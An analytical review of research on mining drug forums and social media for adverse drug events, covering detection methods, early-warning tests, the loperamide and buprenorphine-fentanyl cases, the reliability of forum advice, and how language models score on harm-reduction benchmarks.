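The sites a mining study collects posts from limit what it can find. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 studies published since 2017. Of these, 60% used Twitter (now X) alone, another 18% combined it with other platforms, and only about 5% used posts in languages other than English. Much of the research that people cite in favour of forums is therefore about tweets, which are shorter and less detailed than most forum posts.

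Next, the software has to recognise drugs and effects. It decides whether a post describes a harmful effect, picks out the words that describe it, and matches them to a standard medical term. In one example from Guellil and colleagues' review, someone taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin asked how anyone could sleep when their "stomach is a cement mixer". The review matches this to stomach perforation, a hole in the stomach wall that usually needs emergency surgery, but the post reads more like a complaint about a churning stomach. A count of perforations that included it would be wrong, even though the software had worked as intended.

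Drug names are easier to recognise than effects because there are fewer ways to write them. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* describes a test on hospital notes in which GPT-4, after seeing five examples, had an F1 score of 92.2% for drug names but only 51.8% for harmful effects. An F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the mentions and most of what it finds is right. The prompting method also matters. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, report another study in which GPT-4 scored 92.1% on adverse reactions after researchers prompted it to find and correct its own mistakes. Forums are harder than hospital notes because users write in slang and one street name can cover several substances.

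The software then counts. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the effect) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about a drug (3%) mention seizures, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3% divided by 1%, or 3. Under the traditional rule, a drug and side effect deserve attention if their PRR is at least 2, at least three reports mention them together, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation doesn't require the number of people who take the drug, which is unknown for most street drugs. Without that number, however, the PRR can't show how common seizures are among users. It can also rise because a news story has prompted people to write about a particular side effect.

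Finally, researchers compare their results with an official list, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events or VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. An effect counts as new if it isn't on the list, so more effects count as new when the list is out of date. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* that SIDER, a side-effect database popular with researchers, has not been updated since 2015.

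### New drugs and the NPSfinder crawler

NPSfinder is a crawler, software that visits web pages and copies information from them. Damicom, a company in Rome, built it, and researchers at the University of Hertfordshire use it to look for new psychoactive substances. According to *The Psychonauts' World of Cognitive Enhancers*, the crawler compares every item on a site with those it has already found, without using keywords. This helps because researchers can't search for a drug name they haven't heard. The crawler stores names, chemical formulas and the effects people describe, and researchers check the entries by hand.

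Between November 2017 and February 2020, NPSfinder found 1,344 psychedelics, almost ten times as many as the United Nations and European drug agencies had listed between them. The researchers classed 994 of these as previously unknown and potentially new. A similar search for synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that act like cannabis, found 1,103, of which 863 were on neither official list.

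These totals count names, and a website can list a drug that nobody takes. It might, for example, include a molecule that one chemist made decades ago and nobody has sold. The official lists depend mainly on laboratory findings, hospital cases and reports from regulators. A tenfold difference could mean that the agencies are missing hundreds of drugs that people take, or that hundreds of the names belong to drugs that nobody takes. Finding out would require tracking the 994 names and counting how many of the drugs later turned up in seizures or in patients' blood.

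The newest NPSfinder study, *Crawling into the Unknown* (Deligianni, Vento and colleagues, 2026), explains more fully how the researchers filtered their list. Their crawl ran from January to September 2023 and produced 368 entries, not counting two duplicates. They dropped 120 that were already in NPSfinder's database and 90 for which they found too little evidence of psychoactive effects or misuse, which left 158. In the same period, the European agency described 26 new substances and the UN's drugs office reported 31.

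In this study, "new" means new to NPSfinder's own database. The 158 substances include 25 natural or herbal substances, 23 prescribed medicines and 8 anabolic substances. They include the antidepressant doxepin, the epilepsy medicine carbamazepine, piperine, which makes black pepper hot, and mitragynine, the main active compound in kratom, which forum users had been discussing for years. Excluding those three groups leaves 102, still more than three times either official figure, but some of these are ingredients for making other drugs or substances the body produces when it breaks drugs down.

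The choice of sites changes what the result means even more. Deligianni and colleagues name three main sites. One is the testing programme DrugsData, so a substance listed there has usually been through a laboratory already. Another has "vendors" in its name and is evidently a seller or a guide to sellers. Deligianni and colleagues don't say what kind of site the third is, but they say that some of the places they monitored were "vendor-facing". They name no discussion forum such as Bluelight, but *Novel Synthetic Opioids (NSOs) and Their Evolving Crisis*, which uses a crawl from the same months, describes the tool as collecting data from busy drug forums and websites for psychonauts, people who use drugs to explore altered states of mind.

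The 158 are therefore weak evidence about what forum users know. A seller's page can still be useful because it shows that someone is advertising a drug under that name. But it doesn't show what is in the packet, and its description of the effects is marketing.

Deligianni and colleagues warn against treating their larger number as "direct superiority" over the official systems, which cover different places, use different sources and require stronger evidence. They present crawling as a supplement to those systems that measures what is visible online, which may differ from what people take. They also suggest that crawling can detect signals earlier, but this study compares only totals, not dates. The paper appeared nearly three years after the crawl ended, and only registered researchers can use the software. Even if the crawler spotted a dangerous drug early, someone deciding whether to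 take it in 2023 would probably not have heard about the finding.

### Whether forums come first

Comparing when forums and authorities first mention a drug is a better test of early warning than counting total mentions. The Swiss study *Monitoring new psychoactive substances* (2019) used threads from one large site, Drugs-Forum, to measure how much users discussed 42 substances over time. Interest in some, such as kratom and the stimulant MDPV, lasted a long time, while interest in others soon faded. For 15 substances that the European Union's drug monitoring centre had put through a formal risk assessment, the study also compared the date of the first appearance on the forum with the date of the first official notification. Nine appeared on the forum before the notification or at the same time, and the other six appeared after it.

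This is a much weaker result than Soussan and Kjellgren's, in which forum threads came first for 22 of 25 substances, probably because the teams chose their drugs differently. Soussan and Kjellgren began with the longest threads on three forums, which favours drugs that forum users had taken up. The Swiss researchers began with drugs that officials came to worry about, and looked for them on a single forum. The Swiss comparison is more useful to a health agency, which wants to know how many dangerous drugs a forum would have revealed in time. But 15 is a small number, and watching several forums would presumably have caught more. Neither comparison counted the threads about drugs that never caused trouble, so neither shows how many false leads an agency would have to follow.

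### Side effects in French forums

Most research on side effects concerns licensed medicines, whose official records are good enough to compare forum posts with. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* (Karapetiantz, Bellet and colleagues, 2018) compared posts on French health forums with the national pharmacovigilance database. The six medicines studied included the antidepressants agomelatine and duloxetine and the muscle relaxants tetrazepam and baclofen. French doctors also prescribe baclofen for alcohol dependence.

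Their project collected over 60 million posts and used software to search them for drugs and possible effects. Pharmacists then read 5,149 posts about the six medicines and accepted 1,284, about a quarter, as usable reports. Some of the rejected posts were merely undated or duplicates. Others were questions, replies to someone else's story, or hearsay about a neighbour. In some, the software had mistaken the illness for a side effect.

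The table compares the accepted posts with 2,521 official cases. The percentages are averages across the medicines, because a single baclofen website supplied 58% of the posts and would otherwise dominate the results.

| What the report contained | Forum posts | National database |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age in years | 10% | 94% |
| Patient's sex | 50% | over 99% |
| Dose | 16% | 49% |
| Time between taking the drug and the effect | 24% | 69% |
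| How the patient fared afterwards | 15% | 85% |
| Reason for taking the drug | 58% | 38% |
| A serious reaction | 4% | 46% |
| An unexpected reaction | 24% | 17% |

An investigator needs most of the details missing from the posts, such as the dose, timing and outcome, to judge whether the drug caused the effect. The official cases are easier to assess because health professionals submitted about 95% of them and the centres can ask reporters follow-up questions.

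Forums did better on unexpected reactions, which are those not mentioned in the medicine's official product information. Karapetiantz and colleagues found 193 such effects in the posts that were absent from the national database for these medicines (their abstract says 197). This is the best evidence that forums add information. However, only seven of the 193 came from serious cases, and one of those was "alcoholism", which may have been the illness itself, since baclofen is a treatment for alcohol dependence.

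The kinds of harm also differed. Psychiatric effects made up 24% of the harms in the posts and 11% of those in the database. The database had 137 reports of liver or bile duct problems, compared with three in the posts, and 86 reports of blood disorders, compared with none. People post about effects they can feel, and they can't feel a falling blood-cell count until it makes them ill.

American online reports also include few serious cases. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared a website where patients review their medicines with the Food and Drug Administration's database. For pain linked to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the online reports were serious, compared with 38.2% of the official ones.

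Karapetiantz and colleagues concluded that forums can complement official reporting. They advised against routinely entering posts in the national database and suggested that experts read them only when a particular safety question comes up.

### Tests of early warning

WEB-RADR, a European partnership of regulators, drug companies, academics and patient groups, tested whether counting posts would have revealed known problems before the authorities acted. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, used Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 about 75 medicines. They looked for 200 safety signals that experts had validated and, separately, 62 changes to American drug labels. They retrieved 4.3 million posts for the safety signals and 2.0 million for the label changes, and ran the same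 kinds of calculation on VigiBase reports from the same three years.

| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Area under the curve, label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals found before the official date, at best | 31 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| Label changes found before the official date, at best | 4 of 62 | 17 of 62 |

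The area under the curve is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen real drug problem higher than a randomly chosen false one. The area is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for a coin toss, so counting posts was no better than tossing a coin. VigiBase did better, but still not well, and missed at least two-thirds of the problems before their official dates. Caster and colleagues advised against monitoring posts this way if it takes resources from other safety work.

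Golder and colleagues think the test was unfair. WEB-RADR's software mainly looked for exact matches with a list of terms, an approach they call extremely basic even for its time. This was a serious weakness because the software would have missed anyone who described a symptom in their own words. Better software would find more mentions, but it might also find more false ones, and we can't tell from the study which would matter more. The results also come from two general social networks, where few people write at length about their medicines, so they are weak evidence about specialist forums.

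Researchers at the drug company GSK later tried patient forums as well as Twitter. *Engaging Patients via Online Healthcare Fora* (Powell, Kara and colleagues, 2022) began with five serious side effects that regulators had added to drug labels at least three years after approval. People had hardly discussed three of them online. The other two were spinal fractures after stopping denosumab, a bone medicine, and severe skin reactions to pembrolizumab, a cancer medicine.

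Only the fractures produced enough posts to analyse. Between 2011 and early 2018, when the warning went onto the label, their share of side-effect mentions in denosumab posts rose from 0.27% to 0.52%, an increase of 93%. In the official American reports, a score similar to the PRR rose by 816% over the same period. The rise was visible in the posts but much clearer in the official data. In more than 17,000 posts about pembrolizumab, the software found one mention of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin reaction, while the official database had 26 reports.

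The study also shows how easily software can mistake the disease a drug treats for a side effect. Doctors prescribe denosumab for osteoporosis and pembrolizumab for melanoma, and each disease was one of the most frequent "adverse events" in posts about that drug.

Powell and colleagues had more success when they followed individual forum users and asked them questions. They linked posts by the same author and examined the 16 authors whose posts seemed to contain the most medical detail. For 12 of the 16, the combined posts covered all seven kinds of information the researchers wanted, such as medical history, laboratory results and other medicines, while only one of the 1,672 separate posts did. The researchers also asked 39 people for more details about a side effect. Eight agreed and six replied, usually within a day. The six answered every question, for a fee of $100, and experts could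 then assess four of the six cases. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that follow-up questions can make a post much better evidence.

### What the reviews add

Golder and colleagues examined 60 studies, published from 2017 onwards, that compared social media with another source. Researchers found new or unexpected effects in 24 of the studies, and in nine they found some effects earlier than the other source did. In three, they concluded that routine monitoring wouldn't give earlier warning. Of the 60 teams, 47 supported using social media alongside traditional methods.

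That is a favourable score, but Golder and colleagues counted conclusions without grading the quality of the studies. Only 13 of the 60 teams tried to separate personal experience from other mentions of a side effect, and only six mentioned trying to remove automated accounts or spam. Researchers who build a mining tool may also be more eager to publish when it works. The review left out studies mainly about overdose, drug misuse or drug interactions, which are what people ask an assistant about when they ask about risky drug use, so its results apply to the sedative question only by analogy.

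Language models have helped more with extracting information from posts than with interpreting it. Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of language models in pharmacovigilance, ten of them on social media or similar reports from patients. The models did best at narrow tasks such as identifying a drug and its effect. They were much less reliable at deciding whether the drug had caused the effect, and they often raised false alarms. Most of the studies used old data or standard test sets, and the two reviewers judged that at least 70% had a high risk of bias in their design. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models can sort and extract information under supervision but shouldn't make safety decisions alone.

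*Artificial intelligence in obesity management* describes an analysis of 391,461 Reddit discussions about newer weight-loss medicines, by 116,216 people. It found known side effects and possible new ones, including menstrual changes, anxiety and muscle pain. Nobody had verified the events, and Reddit users don't represent all patients, so the review treats the results as ideas for further research.

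### Detecting a signal and giving correct advice

Investigators can learn from forum posts that are mostly wrong. Suppose thirty people write that a new pill is a mild sedative, that it knocked them out for a day, and that strong coffee is the cure. A toxicologist reading the thread learns that a new pill is circulating and is probably not mild. A user who follows the thread's advice may take the pill and rely on coffee, which doesn't reverse a sedative overdose. The same can happen with real medicines: posts recommending the diarrhoea drug loperamide for opioid withdrawal can alert doctors to this dangerous practice, but can also lead more people to try it.

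The two uses also differ in how much error is acceptable. The French pharmacists could work with software that gave them one usable report for every four posts because they read each post and threw out the rest. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug has no pharmacist to filter the posts. An assistant that repeated whatever the software found would pass on the questions, the hearsay and the confused symptoms along with the real reports.

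A poor detection result doesn't show that forum advice is bad, either. Forum members could warn every newcomer against mixing sedatives without producing a signal of a new side effect, because doctors have known about that danger for decades. An expert would have to check the replies for accuracy to judge the advice, and none of these studies did that.

Finding no forum reports of serious harm from a drug is poor evidence that it is safe. The French posts contained 27 serious cases, compared with 1,150 in the national database. An assistant could still use a signal found in forum posts to add a warning, for example that people have recently described unusually long blackouts after taking pills sold as Xanax.

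## How reliable the advice in drug forums is

Most advice in forum posts can't be judged because nobody knows what happened to the people who followed it. Two pieces of advice about opioid withdrawal can be, because forum users repeated them for years and doctors later studied the same problems. The users were badly wrong about loperamide and largely right about buprenorphine.

### Loperamide

Loperamide (Imodium) is an over-the-counter diarrhoea medicine. It acts on opioid receptors, as heroin does, but at normal doses it works in the gut and hardly reaches the brain. It is a standard treatment for the diarrhoea that opioid withdrawal often causes, according to *Using Named Entity Recognition to Identify Substances Used in the Self-medication*. Forum users went further and recommended taking far more than the label allows, to relieve withdrawal as a whole.

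*A Web-Based Study of Self-Treatment of Opioid Withdrawal Symptoms with Loperamide* (Daniulaityte, Carlson and colleagues, 2012) traced this advice on one drug forum from the first post in 2005 through a steep rise in discussion between 2009 and 2011. *I just wanted to tell you that loperamide WILL WORK* (Daniulaityte, Carlson and colleagues, 2013) analysed a random 258 of about 1,290 posts. Users mainly discussed loperamide as a remedy for withdrawal, and some called it "poor man's" methadone, after an opioid that clinics use to treat dependence. The researchers saw a growing demand for drugs that control withdrawal and presented the posts as an early sign of a new practice, but their abstract doesn't mention effects on the heart.

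Poison centres had been seeing the same practice. In April 2016, the National Drug Early Warning System sent a query to its members and to poison centres, and it reported on the query that year (NDEWS, 2016). Texas had recorded its first case of loperamide misuse in 2003, two years before the first post on the forum that Daniulaityte and colleagues studied, but it saw only 19 cases in 13 years. Nationally, calls about intentional misuse rose from 87 in 2010 to 190 in 2014.

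From 2014 onwards, doctors described patients who developed dangerous heart rhythms after taking large amounts of loperamide. In spring 2016, a team at a poison centre in Syracuse, New York, reported on two people who had tried to treat their own opioid addiction with the drug. Ambulance crews gave both of them naloxone and cardiopulmonary resuscitation, but both died, according to Medical Xpress' *Imodium for a legal high is as dumb and dangerous* (2016).

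The drug forum Bluelight and the US drug regulator, the FDA, both seem to have learned from deaths that high doses of loperamide are dangerous. On 7 June 2016 the FDA (2016) warned that taking more than the recommended dose can cause abnormal heart rhythms and death. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Warning* (2017), the warning followed reports of 48 serious heart cases over almost 40 years, ten of which were fatal and 22 of which involved abuse. By the next day, Bluelight had stated in the title of its main loperamide thread that at least two of its members had died from the drug.

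The harm continued after the warning. In *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022* (Patel, Rine and colleagues, 2023), the rate of serious outcomes more than doubled between 2015 and 2017, then fell by almost two-thirds by 2022. Some of the rise may have come from doctors recognizing more cases. In January 2018, the FDA said it was still receiving reports of deaths and was working with manufacturers to sell loperamide in smaller packs. It also told people to call an ambulance if anyone who has taken the drug faints, has a racing or irregular heartbeat, or won't wake up (FDA, 2018). Patel and colleagues think the agency's measures may have caused the later fall, but they had no comparison group.

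It is hard to tell how many people died because they followed the forums' advice. Patel and colleagues counted 59 deaths. Poison centres classed 33 of them as abuse, meaning that the person probably wanted a high, 11 as suspected suicides, and only three as intentional misuse, the category that best fits someone treating their own withdrawal. But staff could not ask the people who had died why they took the drug, and may have assumed that anyone with a history of addiction wanted a high. Some of those people may also have heard about loperamide from a friend rather than a forum. The NDEWS report does include accounts of users who found instructions online and followed them.

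### Why forum users missed the danger

The posters were probably right that loperamide relieved their withdrawal, since someone who is sweating and sleepless can tell whether a pill has helped. They couldn't judge its safety the same way, because an abnormal heart rhythm may cause no symptoms until the person faints or their heart stops. Finding it earlier takes an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the 48 cases that the FDA reviewed, 24 people had fainted and 13 had gone into cardiac arrest. They had taken loperamide for anywhere from less than a day to 18 months, so someone near the upper end of that range could have posted good reviews for more than a year.

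When someone then died, other members couldn't tell whether that person had died or had recovered and lost interest in the forum. Doctors were often no better able to spot the danger. *Loperamide-Induced Torsades de Pointes*, a report on one of these heart rhythms, describes the drug's effect on the heart as underrecognised among health professionals. A diarrhoea medicine isn't an obvious cause to consider when someone with a history of heroin use collapses.

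Loperamide also had a reputation for being harmless. William Eggleston, who led the report on the two deaths, said that its low price, easy availability, legal status and lack of stigma contributed to its potential for abuse. Forum users had less reason to question a drug sold in pharmacies than a powder from an unknown laboratory.

Soussan and Kjellgren thought forums were valuable because later posts refine earlier ones. This works only if later posts report any harm from following the advice. With loperamide, the replies that would have corrected the advice were the least likely to be posted.

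### Buprenorphine and fentanyl

Buprenorphine, often sold combined with naloxone as Suboxone, is a medicine for opioid dependence. It and methadone reduce deaths by more than half, according to *Outpatient Low-Dose Initiation of Buprenorphine for People Using Fentanyl*. But the first dose of buprenorphine can cause sudden, severe withdrawal, called precipitated withdrawal, if another opioid is still on the patient's opioid receptors. This happens because buprenorphine binds very tightly to the receptors and displaces the other opioid, but activates them only partly. Doctors therefore told patients to wait until withdrawal had started on its own, typically 12 to 24 hours after their last dose of the other opioid.

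Fentanyl made this timing less reliable because it dissolves in fat, builds up in the body with heavy use, and can take days or weeks to clear. People on Reddit began to report precipitated withdrawal even after waiting as long as the standard instructions required.

*Reddit discussions about buprenorphine associated precipitated withdrawal in the era of fentanyl* (2022) examined 267,136 posts from seven opioid subreddits, written between 2012 and April 2021. Mentions of precipitated withdrawal rose from 2 in 2012 to 332 in 2020, and mentions of fentanyl rose with them. This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because the subreddits grew from 245 posts in 2012 to 113,901 in 2020, and any two topics will tend to rise together on a website growing that fast. As a share of all posts, mentions of precipitated withdrawal fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, although the two posts from 2012 are too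 few to establish a trend.

The waiting times are better evidence. In 41 posts, people said how long they had waited before taking the buprenorphine that set off their withdrawal. The median was 40 hours in the 25 posts about fentanyl and 16 hours in the three about heroin. Three posts are too few for a strong comparison, but the fentanyl figure alone contradicts the standard instruction, since most of these people had waited well over a day. Neither median is a safe waiting time, because the sample includes only people who went into withdrawal despite waiting.

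Clinicians later described the same problem. Kawasaki, Liebschutz and colleagues surveyed 396 US prescribers in 2023 and 2024 for *Barriers to Buprenorphine Initiation in Patients Using Fentanyl* (2026). In the year before the survey, 72.0% had seen precipitated or unusually long withdrawal when they started fentanyl users on buprenorphine, and 67.3% had changed their usual procedure. Only about a quarter of the clinicians contacted completed the screening questions, and those with problems to report may have been more willing to take part.

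The Reddit users were ahead of the standard instructions and probably of many prescribers, but not of medicine as a whole. By the time the study came out, doctors had published case reports of the same problem. The remedy that users recommended, the Bernese method, also came from medicine. The patient starts with very small doses of buprenorphine while still taking the other opioid. A medical journal described the method in 2016, and its name first appeared in these subreddits in 2018.

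Reddit users could also learn that precipitated withdrawal was possible without learning how likely it was. D'Onofrio, Hawk and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of Precipitated Withdrawal During a Multisite Emergency Department–Initiated Buprenorphine Clinical Trial*, found it in only nine of 1,200 emergency patients (0.76%), though about three-quarters had tested positive for fentanyl. *Buprenorphine-Precipitated Withdrawal Among Hospitalized Patients Using Fentanyl* reported a rate of 12% among 226 patients. That study included only patients whose level of withdrawal staff had recorded within four hours of the first dose, and staff may have been more likely to record it for patients who looked ill. Garneau, Strain and Fingerhood (2026), in *Challenges With Buprenorphine Initiation in the Fentanyl Era*, also note that published rates vary widely.

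Both rates are much lower than a reader of the subreddits might guess, because people whose first dose went smoothly have less reason to write about it. Exaggerated fear is also harmful if it keeps someone from a medicine that may save their life.

The users' remedy, the Bernese method, has had mixed results. Of the 106 posts that mentioned it, 36 recommended it without any explanation. When San Francisco clinicians tried low-dose starts with outpatients who used fentanyl, 60 of 175 attempts (34%) succeeded. Another outpatient study, *Withdrawal during outpatient low dose buprenorphine initiation in people who use fentanyl*, found that precipitated withdrawal was rare with this approach and mostly happened when patients departed from the plan, though milder withdrawal was fairly common. The users identified a real problem and their solution probably reduces it, but many people who try it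 don't manage to start treatment.

Many of the Reddit posts also suggested getting through the wait with loperamide, kratom or a benzodiazepine. Precipitated withdrawal hardly came up in these subreddits before 2018, so most of this advice appeared after the FDA's loperamide warning. The researchers don't report the amounts, and an ordinary dose of loperamide for diarrhoea would be unremarkable. The benzodiazepine is more worrying, because someone who takes one to sleep through the wait while fentanyl is still in their body is combining two drugs that slow breathing, which is the danger in the sedative question. An assistant that fetched one of these posts for its sound warning about timing could also pass on the dangerous suggestion.

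Forum users got precipitated withdrawal right because it is quick, obvious and survivable. In D'Onofrio and colleagues' nine cases, symptoms peaked between 20 and 116 minutes after the dose, and a person who feels much worse within two hours of taking a medicine can usually guess the cause. All nine patients left the emergency department alive. People like them can describe what happened, and others can compare how long they waited before the dose. Loperamide's effect on the heart was harder for users to detect because it caused no warning symptoms, often took time to appear, and was sometimes fatal at the first sign. Forum users therefore deserve some trust when they describe harms like precipitated withdrawal, but very little when they say that a drug has no hidden danger.

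### What share of posts give good advice

Two cases can't show how often forum advice is good. Researchers have to grade a large sample of posts to find that out. Anderson, Bell and colleagues (2017) did something close to this for three antidepressants in *Using Social Listening Data to Monitor Misuse and Nonmedical Use of Bupropion*. They gathered posts from Bluelight and a smaller forum, Opiophile, and read 7,270 of them. They found 668 mentions of someone misusing one of the drugs, nearly all on Bluelight, and recorded whether the writer encouraged or discouraged the misuse.

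| Antidepressant | Mentions of misuse | Discouraged it | Encouraged it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bupropion | 438 | 40.6% | 12.3% | 47.0% |
| Amitriptyline | 100 | 22.0% | 10.0% | 68.0% |
| Venlafaxine | 130 | 18.5% | 10.8% | 70.8% |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that most posters discouraged misuse of all three drugs, but in their own figures discouragement falls short of half for every drug. Among the posts that took a side, about three-quarters were against misuse, which is still striking for a site that outsiders might expect to promote drug use.

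The judgements behind these percentages were fairly rough. Usually one person coded each post. When all 11 coders graded the same ten posts, their agreement (kappa) was 0.448, compared with 0.81 for the experts who reviewed drug websites in 2001. That test covered only whether a post described misuse and of what kind, not whether it encouraged misuse, which may be harder to decide. Staff of GlaxoSmithKline, which sells bupropion, and someone affiliated with Bluelight co-wrote the study, so both the company and the forum had an interest in the result. But Bluelight's involvement also helped, because its representatives could explain expressions that puzzled the outsiders.

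Forums that discourage misuse aren't necessarily accurate. Posters warned others off bupropion mainly because it was unpleasant to take in the ways people misused it, it could cause seizures, and it didn't produce the effect they wanted. Of these, only the seizures are a serious danger. The forum might have discouraged an equally dangerous but more enjoyable drug much less. Loperamide fits that description, since it gave people relief and they recommended it.

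A warning may also fail to change what the reader does. Anderson and colleagues paraphrase a post by someone who had read several forum accounts of misusing bupropion, most of them negative. They tried it anyway, out of boredom, and regretted it. The study can't show how many other readers took the advice and left the drug alone, because those readers had nothing to post about.

Researchers can instead measure misinformation by counting the posts that contradict official guidance. But the guidance can be wrong, as with Erowid's claim about SSRIs. A post warning that a day's wait was too short would have counted as misinformation because it contradicted the standard instructions of the time. The loperamide posts would rightly have counted too, because they went far beyond the label. A grader can tell the two kinds of post apart only by rechecking disputed posts once better evidence exists.

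### Why 200 good reports prove little

Suppose that 1 use in 500 of some drug causes grave harm, such as a cardiac arrest. The chance that a single use passes without it is 499/500, or 0.998. The chance that 200 uses all pass without it is

0.998^200 = 0.67

So if a forum held a full and honest report of each of those 200 uses, a reader would still find no grave harm 67% of the time. In reality some of the people harmed won't post. If only half of them do, each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a report of grave harm, and the calculation becomes

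0.999^200 = 0.82

The reader would then find nothing alarming 82% of the time. The table extends the example to larger numbers of uses and to a forum where only one in ten harmed people posts.

| Uses | No grave harm reported if everyone harmed posts | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 500 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

With full reporting, 1,500 uses would almost certainly reveal the danger, but with one in ten reporting, the posts would usually show no sign of it. By comparison, if a harm affects 12% of people, the higher estimate for precipitated withdrawal, and everyone posts, the chance that 20 reports include no case is only 8%. Forums can therefore miss a rare harm for years, even if they can find common ones quickly.

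A 1 in 500 risk of grave harm builds up with repeated use, even if it may sound acceptable for a single use. If the risk is the same each time, someone who takes the drug every day for a year has about a 52% chance of grave harm. People who used loperamide for months to treat their withdrawal were also taking a risk repeatedly, whatever its size.

The calculation also assumes that people who post resemble people who only read, and they probably don't. Anderson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 1% of an online community writes the vast majority of its posts, another 9% contribute sometimes, and 90% only read. In a 2012 survey of 897 Bluelight members, the average age was 25 and 76% were male. Good reports from men in their twenties are poor evidence for a woman of 60 with a heart condition. She is also unlikely to find out who wrote the reports, since no single demographic detail, such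 as age or sex, appeared in more than 4% of the antidepressant posts.

Better moderation can't make up for reports that nobody wrote, although moderators can remove false posts, pin warnings and ask members for more details. Bluelight's members, for example, could put the loperamide deaths in a thread title only after they knew about them.

### Not knowing what was in the pill

Loperamide users knew what they were taking because it came in a labelled packet. People who buy street drugs often don't know what they are taking, as the Australian blood tests suggested, so the people who read their reports often don't know either.

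D'Onofrio and colleagues' trial shows the same difficulty among people seeking treatment for opioid dependence. Of the 897 patients whose urine contained fentanyl, 834 (93%) also tested positive for at least one other drug. A post by one of these patients about how fentanyl affected them would nearly always have described a mixture. Prescribers also encounter this problem. In Kawasaki and colleagues' survey, 41% said that xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers add to opioids, was complicating treatment, and 32% said the same of unapproved benzodiazepines.

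These tests show which drugs were in a patient's body, but some patients will have knowingly taken several. To find out how often sellers misdescribe a drug, researchers need to test samples of the drug and compare the results with what buyers were told. Even a reliable average would be of limited use to someone reading a particular thread, because the drug supply differs between cities and changes within months.

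Uncertainty about what a drug contains distorts forum advice in ways that are hard to correct. Two members may compare notes on what they think is the same blue pill when one took a licensed sedative and the other took a counterfeit containing an opioid. Even if both describe the effects truthfully, a reader who combines their reports will be misled.

The comparison of fentanyl and heroin on Reddit has the same weakness, because it relied on what people believed they had used, and some of the heroin may have contained fentanyl. In this case the error probably makes the evidence for the users' theory look weaker, since mixing up the two drugs would make their waiting times look more alike. The true difference may be larger than it appears in the posts.

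This makes reassuring posts especially weak evidence on the sedative question. Forum members who took the same two drugs together and slept well may have had weaker pills, built up more tolerance or been lucky.

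## How accurate assistants are, with and without retrieval

Researchers test an assistant on drug questions by comparing its replies with an answer key they treat as correct, or by asking experts to rate the replies. In the first tests, clinicians rated them. A larger test in 2025 used a key based on harm reduction websites, and most tests of newer models use clinical guidelines or databases. An assistant can score much better or worse depending on the key's source.

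### Early tests with questions from Reddit

The Recovery Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Giorgi, Isman and colleagues (2024), who took 75 questions from subreddits about opioids, cannabis and drinking and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2. Three clinicians from a team of seven rated each answer without being told that a machine had written it. Quality scores averaged 3.92 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 4.18 for LLaMa-2.

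A substance use counsellor who checked the answers for errors was less impressed. The models had invented helplines and scientific papers. Some answers about stopping fentanyl at home didn't advise against it, and some replies to people who mentioned suicidal thoughts didn't suggest professional help. An average rating can hide mistakes like these, and raters may not notice that a helpline is invented unless they call it.

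Giorgi and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether it was safe to stop long-term heroin use abruptly at home, rewording the background 100 times. It answered "no" 77 times and "yes" 23 times. They set its temperature, which controls how much answers vary, to 1.5 instead of the usual 1.0, so ordinary users would probably see the answer change less often.

*Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 239 Reddit posts from 2019 about psychiatric medicines. Two doctors and a medical student decided which posts described an adverse reaction, though all three initially agreed on only 48% of the posts. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, matched their final decision 77% of the time. The models tended to wrongly label posts as describing a reaction. When given no examples, Claude 3 Opus did this with 42% of the posts that described no reaction, and Claude 3 Haiku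 with 97%.

For the 133 posts that described a reaction, a doctor wrote a reference reply. The best model's advice matched the doctor's strategies 70.86% of the time, and the models' advice was on average 12.32% less actionable than the doctor's. The "lived experience" in the paper's title refers to clinicians' experience. Chandra and colleagues didn't score the replies that Reddit users had written, so we can't tell from their study whether the models did better than the forum.

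### HRIPBench

HRIPBench, which Wang and colleagues released in July 2025, is the largest published test of assistants on harm reduction questions. It has 2,160 questions of three types:

- 1,638 yes/no questions about safety, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a particular drug
- 372 questions with a numerical answer, about timing, doses or purity
- 150 questions about whether it is safe to mix two drugs, answered with one of TripSit's risk grades

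Eleven models received every question twice, once to answer from memory and once with three passages retrieved from a library of harm reduction sources. The table shows the results for the yes/no questions. The accuracy columns evidently leave out questions a model failed to answer, because Qwen-3-32B scored 87.4% despite answering only 49.4% of the yes/no questions. The last two columns correct for this by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered.

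| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with retrieval | Correct share of all questions, alone | Correct share of all questions, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 88.0% | 95.3% | 88% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 87.7% | 95.0% | 88% | 95% |
| HuatuoGPT-70B (medical) | 88.2% | 94.7% | 88% | 95% |
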